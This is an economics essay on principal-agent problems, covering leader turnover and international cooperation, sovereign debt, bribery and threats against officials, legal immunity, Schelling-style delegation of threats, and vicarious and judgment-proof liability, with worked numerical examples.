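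Audience costs are hard to measure because a large penalty for cheating deters most leaders from cheating, so researchers see few of them lose office for it. McGillivray and Smith offer John Major's British government as a possible exception. Its support fell by about 15 per cent after it left the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in September 1992 and took a harder line on European integration, even though the economy was doing well and voters generally preferred its position on Europe to Labour's. But voters may have turned against the government because they thought it had mismanaged the currency. Major also stayed in office until 1997, whereas the model predicts that he would have been removed quickly.

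### Evidence from trade and debt

The model predicts that countries with accountable leaders will cooperate more with each other. McGillivray and Smith cite large-sample tests by Brett Ashley Leeds that support this for democracies, but they acknowledge that other theories predict it too. Their theory's predictions about changes of leader are more distinctive. A new leader should make relations depend less on past behaviour, and this should matter most in autocracies, where a quarrel can last as long as the ruler stays in power.

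McGillivray and Smith (2004), in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*, tested this prediction on trade and found larger shifts where domestic institutions concentrate power in the leader. Similarly, governments file and face more trade complaints after a change of leader, and the increase is much larger in autocracies than in democracies. In autocracies, a new leader roughly doubles the rate at which firms seek protection through anti-dumping cases, whereas democracies show no appreciable increase.

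These disputes support the claim about institutions, but they fit less well with the idea that a new leader restores cooperation. A new government may pursue an old violation that its predecessor ignored, so a change of leader can also start a dispute.

The evidence on sovereign debt is also mixed. Dhillon and Sjostrom (2009), in *Leader Reputation and Default in Sovereign Debt*, report that McGillivray and Smith found larger fluctuations in bond prices in non-democracies, as the theory predicts. But they also cite Saiegh, who studied 43 countries from 1971 to 1997 and concluded that knowing whether a country was a democracy was not enough to predict default. Bordo and Oosterlinck studied 29 countries between 1880 and 1913 and found that defaulters had not been much more politically unstable on average than the other countries.

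Voters do not seem to remove leaders for defaulting. In 36 countries where elected leaders defaulted between 1975 and 2005, leaders who defaulted were, if anything, slightly more likely to win re-election. The relationship is weak and may not be causal, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if defaulting made leaders more likely to lose office.

One explanation is that lenders do not regard every default as cheating. Leonel Fernández became president of the Dominican Republic in 2004, after a banking crisis doubled the public debt. He restructured the country's bonds the next year on terms that investors found acceptable, and won re-election in 2008. Lenders had little reason to refuse to deal with him, so voters had little need to remove him to satisfy lenders.

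Dhillon and Sjostrom build a model in which some defaults are excusable. A government borrows for a project, and an economic shock then determines how painful it is to raise taxes to repay the loan. Citizens can see the shock but foreign lenders cannot, so the loan contract cannot excuse repayment in bad times. A democratic leader repays to stay in office, while a dictator repays to keep his reputation, because he will need another loan and citizens cannot replace him with someone lenders trust.

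In this model, a leader who values office more may default more often. Suppose the loan is 1, the project returns 3, shocks are spread evenly from mild to severe, and dishonest leaders are rare enough to ignore. If office is worth 5 to the leader, the most efficient arrangement has him repay in the milder half of cases, and lenders charge 100 per cent interest to cover their losses in the other half. If office is worth only 2.5, he would not repay a loan at that rate. Lenders must instead charge 50 per cent, which covers their losses only if he repays two-thirds of the time. When the leader values office more, the country can therefore borrow on terms that spare it from repaying in more of the bad periods. This result depends on choosing the arrangement that shares risk best, but it means that a low default rate does not always show that exposure is working well for the principal.

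### Mistakes, shared responsibility and successors

The original model assumes that everyone sees correctly who cheated. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (McGillivray and Smith 2005) drops this assumption and also lets countries cooperate to different degrees. Citizens still remove a leader whom foreigners observe cheating if losing cooperation would hurt them more than replacing the leader. Leaders who are easy to replace can therefore commit to deeper and more reliable cooperation.

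A simple extension of the 2000 model gives an idea of how much error it can withstand. Suppose foreigners always detect cheating but also wrongly blame an honest leader with probability e in each period, and citizens replace anyone whom foreigners blame. Honest leaders now expect shorter careers, so they have less to lose by cheating, and the required patience becomes

δ ≥ (T − R)/[(1 − e)(T + ψ − R)].

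With ψ = 3, an error rate of 10 per cent raises the threshold from 0.25 to about 0.28. If foreigners also fail to detect half of all cheating, the threshold rises to about 0.48, and punishing the representative loses nearly all its advantage over punishing the country under perfect observation.

Citizens lose foreign cooperation whether their leader cheated or foreigners blame him by mistake, so they have the same reason to replace him in either case. A foreign government could therefore try to remove a leader it dislikes by refusing to deal with him and calling him a cheat. In McGillivray and Smith's model, a foreign leader who defected against an honest partner would lose office too, but that safeguard fails if her own citizens believe the accusation or cannot remove her.

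It may also be unclear whom to punish. McGillivray and Smith assume that one leader makes every decision, and leave open whether the responsible agent might be a coalition cabinet, a party or a bureaucracy. If a party made the decision, replacing its leader changes little, and a sensible foreign government would keep up the punishment until the party left office. Citizens would then have to change the government, which is harder than replacing a leader. Saiegh found lower default rates under multi-party coalitions than under single-party governments, so sharing power need not make a government less reliable. But his explanation, that coalition partners block transfers from holders of government debt to taxpayers, does not involve foreigners targeting a leader.

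Successors do not always start with a clean record either. Before Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won Brazil's presidential election in 2002, the currency fell sharply and the risk premium on government bonds rose at the prospect of his victory. He had not broken any promise to lenders as president, but they already had views about what a left-wing leader might do.

Brooks, Cunha and Mosley (2019), in *Elections, Ideology and Experience?*, examined monthly bond spreads and the price of insurance against default in 74 developing countries from 1994 to 2015. Elections did not shift average borrowing costs, but volatility was greatest when new governments took office. Investors seem less sure what to expect from a new government, whereas in the model they resume cooperation at once. The averages do not directly test the model, though, because they include many elections in which the outgoing leader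 had not cheated anyone.

Uncertainty about whether foreigners will cooperate with a successor makes citizens less willing to remove a leader who cheats. Suppose foreigners will accept a new leader with probability one half, and will otherwise never cooperate with the country again. The largest loss that citizens would accept to remove a cheat then halves, from 0.67 to 0.33 at δ = 0.4. But a leader who expects to be removed for cheating has more reason to keep the agreement, because cheating could now end foreign cooperation with his country as well as his time in office. Some doubt about the successor can therefore strengthen the leader's promise if citizens lose little by removing him, but if they would lose a lot, the same doubt may lead them to keep a cheat in office.

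## Why an insulated agent can resist threats and carry them out

A sanction that makes an agent keep a promise can also make it give in to an outsider's threats. In the one-shot game, a sanction of 13.3 was enough to keep the agent honest when the court rarely punished honest agents. If an outsider can impose that sanction whenever she likes, she can demand any concession that lowers the principal's payoff by less than 13.3. An aligned agent will agree, because it loses less by conceding than by being sanctioned. The deal was worth 10 to the principal, so the outsider can take all of that and up to 3.3 more. With an insulated agent, the principal would have had no deal but would have lost nothing.

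A court that examines the facts weakens the outsider's threat without removing it. Suppose the outsider has to make a false accusation, the court believes one false accusation in ten, and the agent spends 1 on its defence either way. The agent loses 2.33 on average by refusing her, so she can still extract concessions worth up to that much. The more the sanction depends on whether the agent broke the promise, the less an outsider can get by threatening an honest agent.

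Barron and Guo (2020), in *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments*, show that cooperation can collapse when punishment does not depend on conduct. In their model, an employer deals with a series of workers. Each worker decides how hard to work, the employer decides what to pay, and the worker can then tell later workers that she cheated, so that they punish her. Fear of these reports gives her a reason to pay. But a worker can also do nothing and threaten to report her unless she pays. A threat strong enough to make her pay someone who worked hard is also strong enough to make her pay someone who didn't, so nobody has a reason to work.

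Barron and Guo's remedy lets workers who did the job trigger a harsher punishment than workers who did not. Investigating the workers' effort typically helps, but investigating the employer's payments typically doesn't, because it reveals whether she paid but not whether she owed anything. Similarly, a court that wants to protect an exposed agent from extortion has to ask whether the outsider was entitled to what she demanded.

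Extortion of this kind happened in the early years of eBay, when sellers could review buyers. Some sellers threatened to leave bad reviews for buyers who complained. Barron and Guo cite research by Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, who found that these threats reduced sellers' effort and buyers' satisfaction.

### Officials who face bribes and threats

In *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella 2003), an honest and able leader may adopt bad policies or delay reforms because interest groups can harass him. His wish to be re-elected would lead him to choose good policies in every situation if there were no pressure groups, but under the threat of harassment he chooses them only in some. Most economic models of political influence instead assume that interest groups get their way by offering money, in which case honest officials would be enough to secure good policy.

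An aligned agent would behave similarly. If a group can make it lose 13.3, the agent will go ahead with a reform worth 20 to the principal but drop one worth 10.

Di Tella told ProMarket that he had known good people in government who took no money and still could not deliver good regulation. They worried about what smear campaigns or long lawsuits would do to them and their families, and in the cases he saw, their parties often left them to face the consequences alone. This is one economist's impression, but bribery alone would not explain the failures he describes.

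Dal Bó and Di Tella suggest making pressure more expensive to exert and making office more rewarding. They add that voters may do well to ignore negative reports about a politician's private life. In McGillivray and Smith's model, by contrast, citizens dismiss any leader whom foreigners blame, rightly or wrongly.

Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, let groups combine bribes and threats. The title means "silver or lead?", the choice that Colombian drug cartels gave judges and other officials between a bribe and a bullet. In the model, an official earns a wage w and controls something that a group wants. The group offers a bribe B and threatens harm H if he refuses. Taking part in a corrupt deal costs him C, which could represent guilt, the cost of secrecy or the risk of detection. He gets w + B − C if he accepts and w − H if he refuses, so he accepts if

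B ≥ C − H.

Each unit of threatened harm therefore saves the group a unit of bribe. But some officials cannot accept a bribe, because they are incorruptible or someone is watching them, and the group must then bear the cost of carrying out its threat. Bribes and threats also become increasingly expensive to deliver as they grow. For both reasons, the group uses a mixture of bribes and threats.

Suppose C is 10, four officials in five can accept, and a bribe or threat of size x costs the group x²/10 to deliver. The group's cheapest combination is a bribe of 2 and a threat of 8. With bribes alone, it would have to offer 10, and would do so only for a favour worth at least 10. When it can also make threats, a favour worth 2 is enough. Threats thus make corruption more common and bribes smaller. Dal Bó and colleagues think this may partly explain why interest groups seem to spend so little on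 politics compared with what they stand to gain.

Threats also reduce the quality of officials. In the example, the official ends up with w − 8 whether he accepts or refuses, so at a wage of 50 the job is worth only 42 to him. People in the model earn a private-sector wage equal to their ability, so nobody with an ability above 42 applies. With bribes alone, the official would receive just enough to cover the cost of corruption, the job would still be worth 50, and more able people would apply.

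Making bribes easier to pay can help some officials and hurt others. If the cost of delivering a bribe halves, the group switches to a bribe of 3.3 and a threat of 6.7, which leaves officials who were already under pressure better off. But groups seeking favours worth between 1.7 and 2 now find it worthwhile to pressure officials too, and those officials are worse off than when no group was pressuring them.

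An armed group can influence many officials with a threat it rarely carries out. In June 2002, the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, demanded that 463 mayors resign. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned.

### Why outsiders carry out costly threats

The bribe-and-threat model assumes that the group will do what it threatens. This needs explaining, because punishing someone often leaves the punisher worse off. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice can destroy Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000 for not doing so. If Bob refuses, Alice would lose $500 by carrying out the threat and gain nothing.

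But an outsider who expects to make more threats may punish an agent who refuses, because doing so protects her reputation. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) models a group that approaches a series of officials, who are unsure whether it is the kind that always punishes. In the paper's example with ten officials, the group would have to pay each of them 3 without threats, but its reputation lets it pay the early ones only 1.7. The payment rises for the last few, because the group has fewer future deals to protect and so is less likely to punish a refusal.

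An agent therefore has more to fear from an industry that will also deal with the agent's successors than from a supplier who will never return. But an outsider who loses little by punishing, or who enjoys revenge, is dangerous even if she deals with the agent only once.

Judges can also extort. Dal Bó and colleagues use their reputation model to explain why a corrupt judge might impose unduly harsh sentences on defendants who do not bribe her. The harsh sentences make later defendants willing to pay more. A principal who relies on such a judge to make its agent's promises credible gives the judge a way to extort the agent.

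### When immunity reduces corruption

Legal immunity can protect an official from false charges, though not from violence. It also protects him from true charges, so its effect on corruption depends on how well the courts tell the two apart.

Dal Bó and colleagues add courts to the bribe-and-threat model. The courts catch a share θ of officials who take bribes, and those officials lose both the bribe and their wage. The courts also dismiss the same share θ of false accusations. Immunity of degree i, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, reduces the risk of detection and the harm from false accusations in the same proportion. Let M be the moral cost of taking a bribe. An official who accepts the bribe gets

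(w + B)[1 − θ(1 − i)] − M,

while an official who refuses gets

w − (1 − i)(1 − θ)H.

Suppose the wage is 50, the moral cost is 20, and a false accusation that the court does not dismiss would cost the official 20. The table shows the smallest bribe he would accept.

| Accuracy of the courts, θ | Smallest bribe without immunity | Smallest bribe with full immunity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.8 | 20 |
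| 2/9 (about 0.22) | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 280 | 20 |

The courts cannot punish an immune official, so the bribe only has to cover his moral cost of 20. When the courts are very inaccurate, immunity makes him more expensive to corrupt, because he can refuse without worrying about false charges. With accurate courts, it makes him much cheaper to corrupt, because he no longer risks punishment for taking the bribe. The effect changes direction when θ equals H/(w + M + H). A real group would adjust its threats in response, but Dal Bó and colleagues show that immunity still reduces corruption when courts are bad enough and increases it when they are good enough.

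In countries with good courts, immunity may still attract more capable officials while increasing corruption. Because immunity weakens the threats officials face, the job is worth more to them. A government would then have to choose between officials who are more capable and officials who are harder to bribe.

An aligned agent avoids this trade-off because it would not betray the principal for a bribe. In the model, more immunity always reduces the influence of groups that can only use threats. The case for exposing an aligned agent to good courts therefore depends on the value of its promises, not on preventing bribery.

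Argentina's financial crisis illustrates how exposure to legal action can affect officials' decisions and recruitment. In 2002, banks could easily take legal action against the officials who regulated them. The International Monetary Fund asked Argentina to give the central bank's president and directors legal immunity. The bank's president, Mario Blejer, also called for it, partly because he was struggling to attract distinguished professionals to the board. Congress refused, and he resigned. Gale and Vives, whom Dal Bó and colleagues quote, warned that supervisors without legal protection might let a troubled bank keep operating or even help it. The episode fits the model, but an economic collapse gives people other reasons to turn down a job at a central bank.

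Harassing an official with false accusations is effective partly because the public cannot easily distinguish them from true ones. In an earlier working paper, also called *Plata o Plomo?*, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2002) give the example of Pedro Pou, whom Argentina's president dismissed as head of the central bank in 2001. Many analysts thought Pou lost his job because he had quarrelled with the economy minister over monetary policy, but he had also been accused of mismanaging the bank during a $4.5 billion money-laundering scheme.

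### Why courts protect officials from lawsuits

Officials who can be sued may be too cautious even if nobody threatens them. For example, a prosecutor might be deciding whether to bring a case worth 4 to the public. If she brings it, there is a 5 per cent chance that the defendant will later sue her and wrongly win 100, so she expects to lose 5. If she drops it, nobody will sue her. She will therefore drop the case even if she is perfectly aligned with the public. A higher salary would not help, because she would receive it whether or not she brought the case.

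American courts have used this argument to justify official immunity. In *Gregoire v. Biddle* (1949), a man who said he was French sued two attorneys general and other officials for detaining him as a German for more than four years. Judge Learned Hand held that the officials were immune even if they had acted maliciously. He thought guilty officials should pay if courts could confine lawsuits to them. But courts cannot know who is guilty before a trial, and Hand feared the burden and risk of trials would discourage most officials from doing their duty.

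The US Supreme Court gave a similar reason for protecting judges in *Pierson v. Ray* (1967). Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that losing parties can correct a judge's errors by appealing, and that letting them also sue the judge would encourage intimidation. An appeal can reverse a decision without punishing the person who made it. An outsider who relies on an agent's commercial promise may have no such remedy, because they may already have delivered the goods.

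Critics object that immunity also protects officials who do serious wrong on purpose. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in *Pierson*, agreed that judges should not be liable for honest mistakes, but he would have let people sue a judge who knowingly violated their rights. The Supreme Court again sided with the judge in *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), holding that a woman could not sue him for approving her sterilisation when she was 15. The Indiana judge had granted her mother's request without holding a hearing or appointing anyone to represent the girl, who was told that surgeons were removing her appendix.

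Hand would answer Douglas that any plaintiff can claim that an official acted knowingly, so honest officials would still have to go through trials. This objection matters less if courts can dismiss weak claims early. In *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982), the Supreme Court tried to make early dismissal easier in claims against many executive officials by making them liable only for violating clearly established rights that a reasonable person would have known about. Judges can often apply this test without a trial about the official's motives. In the one-shot game, the rule reduces q, the probability of a wrongful sanction, but when courts have not dealt with that kind of wrong before, it also reduces p, the probability of a sanction after a real breach.

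Critics can also reply that officials have less reason to be over-cautious if their employers pay the damages. We need evidence to know how much the threat of being sued changes officials' conduct, but the judges who created these immunities mostly relied on their own predictions.

An exposed agent can sometimes resist threats because it cannot give the outsider what she wants. Schelling mentions numbered traffic tickets that police officers cannot erase. Once an officer has written down a car's licence number, the driver gains nothing by threatening him. A secret ballot makes voters poor targets for intimidation because they cannot show how they voted. Employers can also make watchmen harder to threaten or bribe by rotating them or assigning them in random pairs.

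In the bribe-and-threat model, another option is to give officials control over fewer resources. If nothing an official controls is worth a bribe or a threat, groups will leave him alone. But a principal who takes decisions away from officials loses some of the benefits of delegating to them.

The outsider has to know about these protections before she makes her threat. Schelling points out that if she has already committed herself to punishing a refusal, an agent who refuses anyway leaves both sides worse off. If outsiders mistake an insulated agent for an exposed one, they may make the same threats as before, and the principal may suffer if they try to carry out those threats by other means.

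### Delegating a threat

A principal may want to make threats of its own, but outsiders will ignore them if the principal would lose by carrying them out. Schelling suggests handing the matter to an agent whose pay or reputation depends on carrying out the threat and who is not responsible for any further losses. His half-serious example is a driver who is insured against every consequence of a crash. If other drivers know that he has no reason to avoid a collision, they have to give way.

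Schelling's agent has a personal reason to act and is also protected from the consequences. Insulating an aligned agent gives it only the protection, and it still takes into account any harm to the principal.

For example, suppose a customer owes a company 6, and recovering the money in court would cost the company 4. The customer warns the company's manager that if he sues, she will damage his career, which would cost him 5. An exposed manager expects 6 − 4 − 5 = −3 from suing, so he does not sue and the customer keeps the money. An insulated manager expects 6 − 4 = 2, so he is willing to sue. If the customer knows this, she pays, and the company gets 6 without going to court.

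If recovering the money would cost the company 7, an insulated manager would not sue either, because the company would lose 1 by suing. The customer would expect this and refuse to pay. To make the threat credible, the company would need an agent with different goals, such as a debt collector who earns a fee for each lawsuit and does not care what the lawsuits cost the company.

Let v be what the principal gains from carrying out a threat, k what it costs the principal, and r the retaliation that would fall on an exposed agent. Insulation changes an aligned agent's decision only if

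0 < v − k < r.

Many threats fail this condition because carrying them out would hurt the principal more than help it. Schelling's examples include threatening massive retaliation against a small encroachment and threatening a costly strike over a few cents an hour. An aligned agent would refuse to carry out either threat even if nobody could punish it.

The outsider may also be able to retaliate against the principal. If the customer cannot hurt the manager but can take away business worth 5 to the company, an insulated manager will count that loss and not sue. Insulation is therefore most useful when outsiders can punish the agent more easily than they can punish the principal. Principals in that position also benefit the most from an exposed agent when they need to make promises, so their choice depends partly on whether they rely more on promises or on threats.

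A threat also works only if the outsider expects not to be harmed once she gives in. The customer can expect this because the company has nothing to sue for after she has paid. But suppose a company threatens to reveal a rival's misconduct unless the rival leaves a market. If the company would still gain from revealing the misconduct after the rival left, an insulated aligned agent would reveal it anyway, so the rival has no reason to leave. An insulated agent can make the threat more believable, but not the promise of restraint if the rival complies. Schelling describes a game with this structure, in which a player must make both a threat and a promise.

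### Agents with different goals

A principal can gain by choosing an agent whose goals differ from her own, as research on competition between firms shows. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) found that owners who want to maximise profits will almost never tell their managers to do so if each firm's managers know the other managers' incentives. An owner can use her manager's incentives to change what a rival does.

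Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 30 per unit, and the market price is 90 minus their total output. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 20 units and earns 400. Now suppose one owner tells her manager to maximise an equal mix of profit and sales revenue. The manager behaves as if each unit cost only 15, so the firm expands to 30 units, and the rival responds by cutting its output to 15. The first firm now earns 450 and the rival earns 225.

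The rival's owner can do the same. When each owner chooses the best incentives given the other's choice, both managers put 60 per cent weight on profit and 40 per cent on revenue. Each firm then makes 24 units and earns 288, less than the 400 it would earn if both managers maximised only profit. But neither owner wants to change back, because an owner who did so alone would earn only 256. Customers benefit because the price falls from 50 to 42.

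Whether an aggressive manager is best can depend on how rivals respond. Bose and Gupta (2012), in *Managerial delegation in multimarket oligopoly*, summarise results by Vickers (1985), Fershtman and Judd, and others. Delegation makes competition more aggressive if rivals respond to a firm's aggression by holding back. It makes firms behave more collusively if rivals respond with more aggression, as typically happens when firms compete on price. But Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, found that price and quantity competition lead to the same outcome if owners have enough control over their managers' incentives, for example if they can reward a manager according to the rival's profits as well as the firm's own.

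Legal immunity would not have the same effect as these incentives. If the rival in the example cut its output to 15 units, a manager who cared only about profit would make 22.5 units, not 30. The rival would foresee this and would not cut back so far. The strategy works only if the manager wants something other than profit and rivals know it, so a secret change to the contract could undermine it.

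Rogoff's central banker, who dislikes inflation more than society does, also keeps a commitment because of different goals. A simple version of the model shows how far the banker's goals should differ from society's. Suppose unexpected inflation raises employment one for one, and random shocks with mean 0 and variance 1 also move employment. Society's loss is the square of inflation plus the square of the gap between employment and a target 1 above its normal level. The banker minimises the same loss but multiplies the inflation term by A. Inflation then averages 1/A, and a share A/(1 + A) of each shock affects employment.

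| Banker's weight on inflation, A | Average inflation | Share of a shock that reaches employment | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as society) | 1 | 50% | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 67% | 1.81 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 75% | 1.74 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 80% | 1.74 |
| Cares only about inflation | 0 | 100% | 2.00 |

Society does best in this example with a banker whose weight on inflation is about 3.2.

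Making the banker immune from lawsuits would not change these figures, because the temptation to create inflation comes from what society wants, not from threats against the banker. An immune banker with a weight of 1 would still produce average inflation of 1. But a banker with a weight of 3 might lower interest rates if commercial banks could sue him personally for keeping them high. A country whose wage setters distrust its promises and whose banks harass their regulators may therefore need a central banker who is both more averse to inflation than society and immune from lawsuits.

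## Why some would penalise the principal rather than the agent

When a company cheats a supplier, the supplier would usually rather sue the company than the manager who negotiated the deal, because the company has more money. If the manager is aligned with the company, the prospect of that lawsuit should deter him as much as the prospect of being sued himself, because he weighs the company's loss against whatever it would gain from the breach.

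Suppose that the court in the one-shot game imposes the sanction s on the principal instead of the agent, again with probability p after a breach and q after an honoured deal. The principal expects b − qs if the agent honours the deal and b + g − ps if the agent breaks it. An insulated aligned agent therefore honours the deal if

(p − q)s ≥ g.

This is the same condition as for an exposed agent. If the court divides the sanction between the principal and the agent, the agent adds the parts together, so only the total matters. The principal's cost is also the same: with p = 0.5 and q = 0.05, it loses 0.67 on average to wrongful sanctions, which is what it would otherwise have paid the agent for bearing that risk.

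The agent's own exposure to punishment therefore adds nothing if the principal can pay the sanction and the court can reach the principal. Even a program with nothing to lose would keep the promise if it was aligned. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) likewise consider strict liability the most plausible rule when a firm's agents act only in its interests. Under this rule, the firm is liable whether or not it was at fault.

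The principal would also face the penalty whoever made the decision, so it could not escape by dismissing the agent and breaking the promise itself.

The principal may also be better able to bear the risk. The risk-averse agent in the earlier example wanted 1.31 to accept the risk of a 13.3 sanction, but a risk-neutral principal would accept it for 0.67, its average cost. *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes, 1984) gives several reasons why principals usually mind such losses less. They tend to be richer than their agents, they may have many agents whose losses average out, and a company can spread a loss over thousands of shareholders.

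Courts may also find it easier to establish that a company broke a contract than to identify the employee responsible. If q = 0.05 in both cases, but a breach leads to a sanction half the time when the company is the target and only a fifth of the time when an employee is, the sanction has to be 40 for the employee, compared with 13.3 for the company. Targeting the employee therefore raises the expected cost of wrongful sanctions from 0.67 to 2.

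But outsiders can still use the sanction as a threat if it falls on the principal, because an aligned agent will make concessions to spare the principal too. Moving the sanction helps only against threats that would hurt the agent personally. For example, if banks harass their regulators with lawsuits, a country could make the regulators immune and let the banks sue the agency instead. An aligned regulator would still care about the agency's losses, but would no longer fear losing her house.

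### When the principal cannot pay enough

The principal's liability and the agent's are interchangeable only if the principal has enough to lose. Suppose a court can take only 8 from the principal. With the same p and q, the expected penalty is 0.45 × 8 = 3.6, which is less than the gain of 6 from breach, so the outsider will stay out. If the court can also take 6 from the agent, the promise becomes credible again.

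| Who faces the sanction | Amount the court can take | Deterrence, (p − q)s | Does the agent keep the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal only | 8 | 3.6 | No |
| Agent only | 6 | 2.7 | No |
| Both | 14 | 6.3 | Yes |

Together, the principal and the agent expect to lose 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 to wrongful sanctions. After compensating the agent for his share of that loss, the principal is left with 9.3, compared with nothing if there were no deal.

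Legal immunity has the same effect as poverty. If no court can penalise a foreign government, its agent has to face the whole sanction of 13.3 for the government's promise to be credible, however rich the government is.

Some sanctions also work only on people. A court cannot send a company to prison, and a medical board can revoke a surgeon's licence but has no such power over a hospital's shareholders. Suppose the principal is a company with no assets, and its agent considers a prison term as bad as losing 20. The threat of prison provides deterrence of 9, more than enough to secure the promise, and the agent wants only 1 in extra wages for the risk of wrongful imprisonment.

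### The judgment-proof problem

Liability is a weaker deterrent for people who cannot pay in full, whether they are principals or agents. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) studied people who can reduce their risk of causing an accident by taking care. Someone with $30,000 treats liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because they can lose no more than that. They therefore take too little care, and may take up activities that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

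In Shavell's model, each extra unit of care reduces the risk by less than the previous one. For example, suppose an accident would do $100,000 of harm, and taking care that costs x thousand dollars in effort reduces its probability to 0.2e^(−x). The efficient amount of care, about $3,000, minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. A risk-neutral person facing strict liability instead minimises the cost of care plus their own expected payment.

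The table compares strict liability with a negligence rule, under which people pay only if they took less than the efficient amount of care.

| Assets | Care under strict liability | Accident risk under strict liability | Accident risk under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $0 | 20% | 20% |
| $30,000 | $1,790 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $40,000 | $2,080 | 2.5% | 1% |
| $100,000 | $3,000 | 1% | 1% |

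The negligence rule works better for people with moderate assets because taking enough care frees them from liability, whereas under strict liability it only makes liability less likely. In this example, anyone with more than about $37,000 takes full care under the negligence rule, but people with much less still find it cheaper to be careless and risk losing what they have.

Insurance could make up for missing assets, but judgment-proof people have little reason to buy it. If someone with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for liability they would never have had to meet themselves. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance leads people to take efficient care if insurers can observe how careful they are and set premiums accordingly. If insurers cannot, fully insured people have no reason to take care and may be less careful than uninsured people who could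 lose their savings.

Another option is to require minimum assets. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has expected losses of only about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude some people who would gladly have paid the expected losses. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, returns to both remedies and again warns that they may keep people with few assets out of worthwhile activities.

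Shavell's other remedies include safety regulation, criminal penalties and extending liability to someone connected with the person who caused the harm. For instance, courts sometimes hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary, which makes it harder for a principal to avoid liability by acting through a company with little money. Extending liability reduces risk to the extent that the connected person has assets at stake and can control what the other does. An employer often has both the assets and the control.

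### Vicarious liability

A principal can be vicariously liable for wrongs that it did not order or encourage. Arlen and Kraakman explain that in the United States a firm can be criminally liable for what its clerks and truck drivers do at work, even when they disobey instructions. But according to ProMarket, many states and foreign jurisdictions limit liability to the board or senior management, which can shield the company and its shareholders.

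Sykes compares vicarious liability, under which the victim can collect from the principal or the agent, with personal liability, under which only the agent has to pay. He assumes that the principal and agent agree on the contract that serves them best, though their goals may differ. If the agent can pay any judgment in full and bargaining is easy, it should make little difference which rule applies, because the two can shift the liability by contract. A liable principal can require the agent to reimburse it, and a principal that is not liable can offer to pay the damages the agent owes.

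This result resembles the one in the one-shot game but has a different cause. An aligned agent cares about the principal's fine without any contract, whereas Sykes's agent cares only because the contract passes some of the fine on to him.

The result fails when the agent is judgment-proof, because personal liability then leaves part of the loss with the victim. Suppose a driver with $50,000 has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $500,000 of harm. Together, he and the principal expect to pay $9,000 a year less than if he could pay in full. Principals may hire agents with few assets for this reason. Such businesses also expand too much, because their prices do not cover all the harm they cause.

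Bargaining costs also matter. An employer's right to reimbursement from an employee is worth little if suing him costs more than he owns, and Sykes cites evidence that employers very rarely use it. So in practice, vicarious liability leaves most of the loss with the employer.

When the principal can easily observe how careful the agent is, vicarious liability works well. The principal tells the agent what precautions to take and withholds his fee or dismisses him if he disobeys. A small penalty is enough because the principal can impose it every time the agent disobeys, whether or not anyone is harmed.

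If the principal cannot observe the agent's care, it has to reward him for avoiding accidents or penalise him for having them. But if an accident would already bankrupt the agent, a larger penalty has no effect because he has nothing more to lose. Sykes suggests that vicarious liability could make such an agent less careful. The liability makes hiring him less profitable, which may reduce his pay, and an agent who earns less loses less by going bankrupt.

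Kornhauser (1982), in *An Economic Analysis of the Choice Between Enterprise and Personal Liability*, reached the more favourable conclusion that enterprise liability produces greater care in the private sector. According to Sykes, Kornhauser objected that a rational principal who could hire the agent for less would already have done so under personal liability. Sykes replied that this assumes agents have no bargaining power. Skilled or unionised workers often earn more than the minimum they would accept, and an employer facing new liabilities may negotiate away some of the excess.

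The disagreement is limited, because Sykes thinks any fall in care would usually be small. He also describes how vicarious liability could increase care. Suppose an agent with assets of 50 might cause a loss of either 10 or 100. A court can take 10 from him after the small loss and 50 after the large one. A liable principal can write a contract that takes all 50 in either case, which gives the agent more reason to be careful. The principal can also look for an agent with more to lose.

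Kornhauser did not extend his conclusion to government. He argued that the crucial question in the public sector is whether to impose liability on either the public body or its employee at all, rather than which of them should bear it.

### Penalties for both the firm and the employee

A firm that pays for all the harm its employees cause will want them to be careful, but it may not be able to punish them enough. If it dismisses them, they may find another job, and if it sues them, they may have little to collect. The state can often collect more, because people who risk jail for not paying a fine have a strong incentive to borrow from friends and relatives. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, argue that the state should therefore sometimes penalise employees even when their firm is liable.

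In their example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm. Its probability is 4 per cent if an employee is careless and 1 per cent if he is careful. Care is worthwhile because it costs him $2,000 in effort and reduces the expected harm by $15,000. He will take the job only if he expects to earn at least $30,000 after the cost of any care, and the most the firm can do after an accident is withhold his wages.

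The employee will take care only if an accident would cost him at least $2,000/(0.04 − 0.01), or about $66,700. This is the formula for the smallest sufficient sanction in the one-shot game, with the cost of care in place of the gain from breach. But a wage that just compensates a careful employee is only $32,323, so he does better by being careless and accepting a greater risk of losing it.

Now suppose that the state fines him $100,000 after an accident. With his wage, he has more than $130,000 at stake and takes care.

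| Penalties after an accident | Expected wage | Firm's expected damages | Firm's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm pays $500,000, no fine for the employee | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Firm pays $500,000, employee pays $100,000 | $33,000 | $5,000 | $38,000 |
| Firm pays $400,000, employee pays $100,000 | $33,000 | $4,000 | $37,000 |

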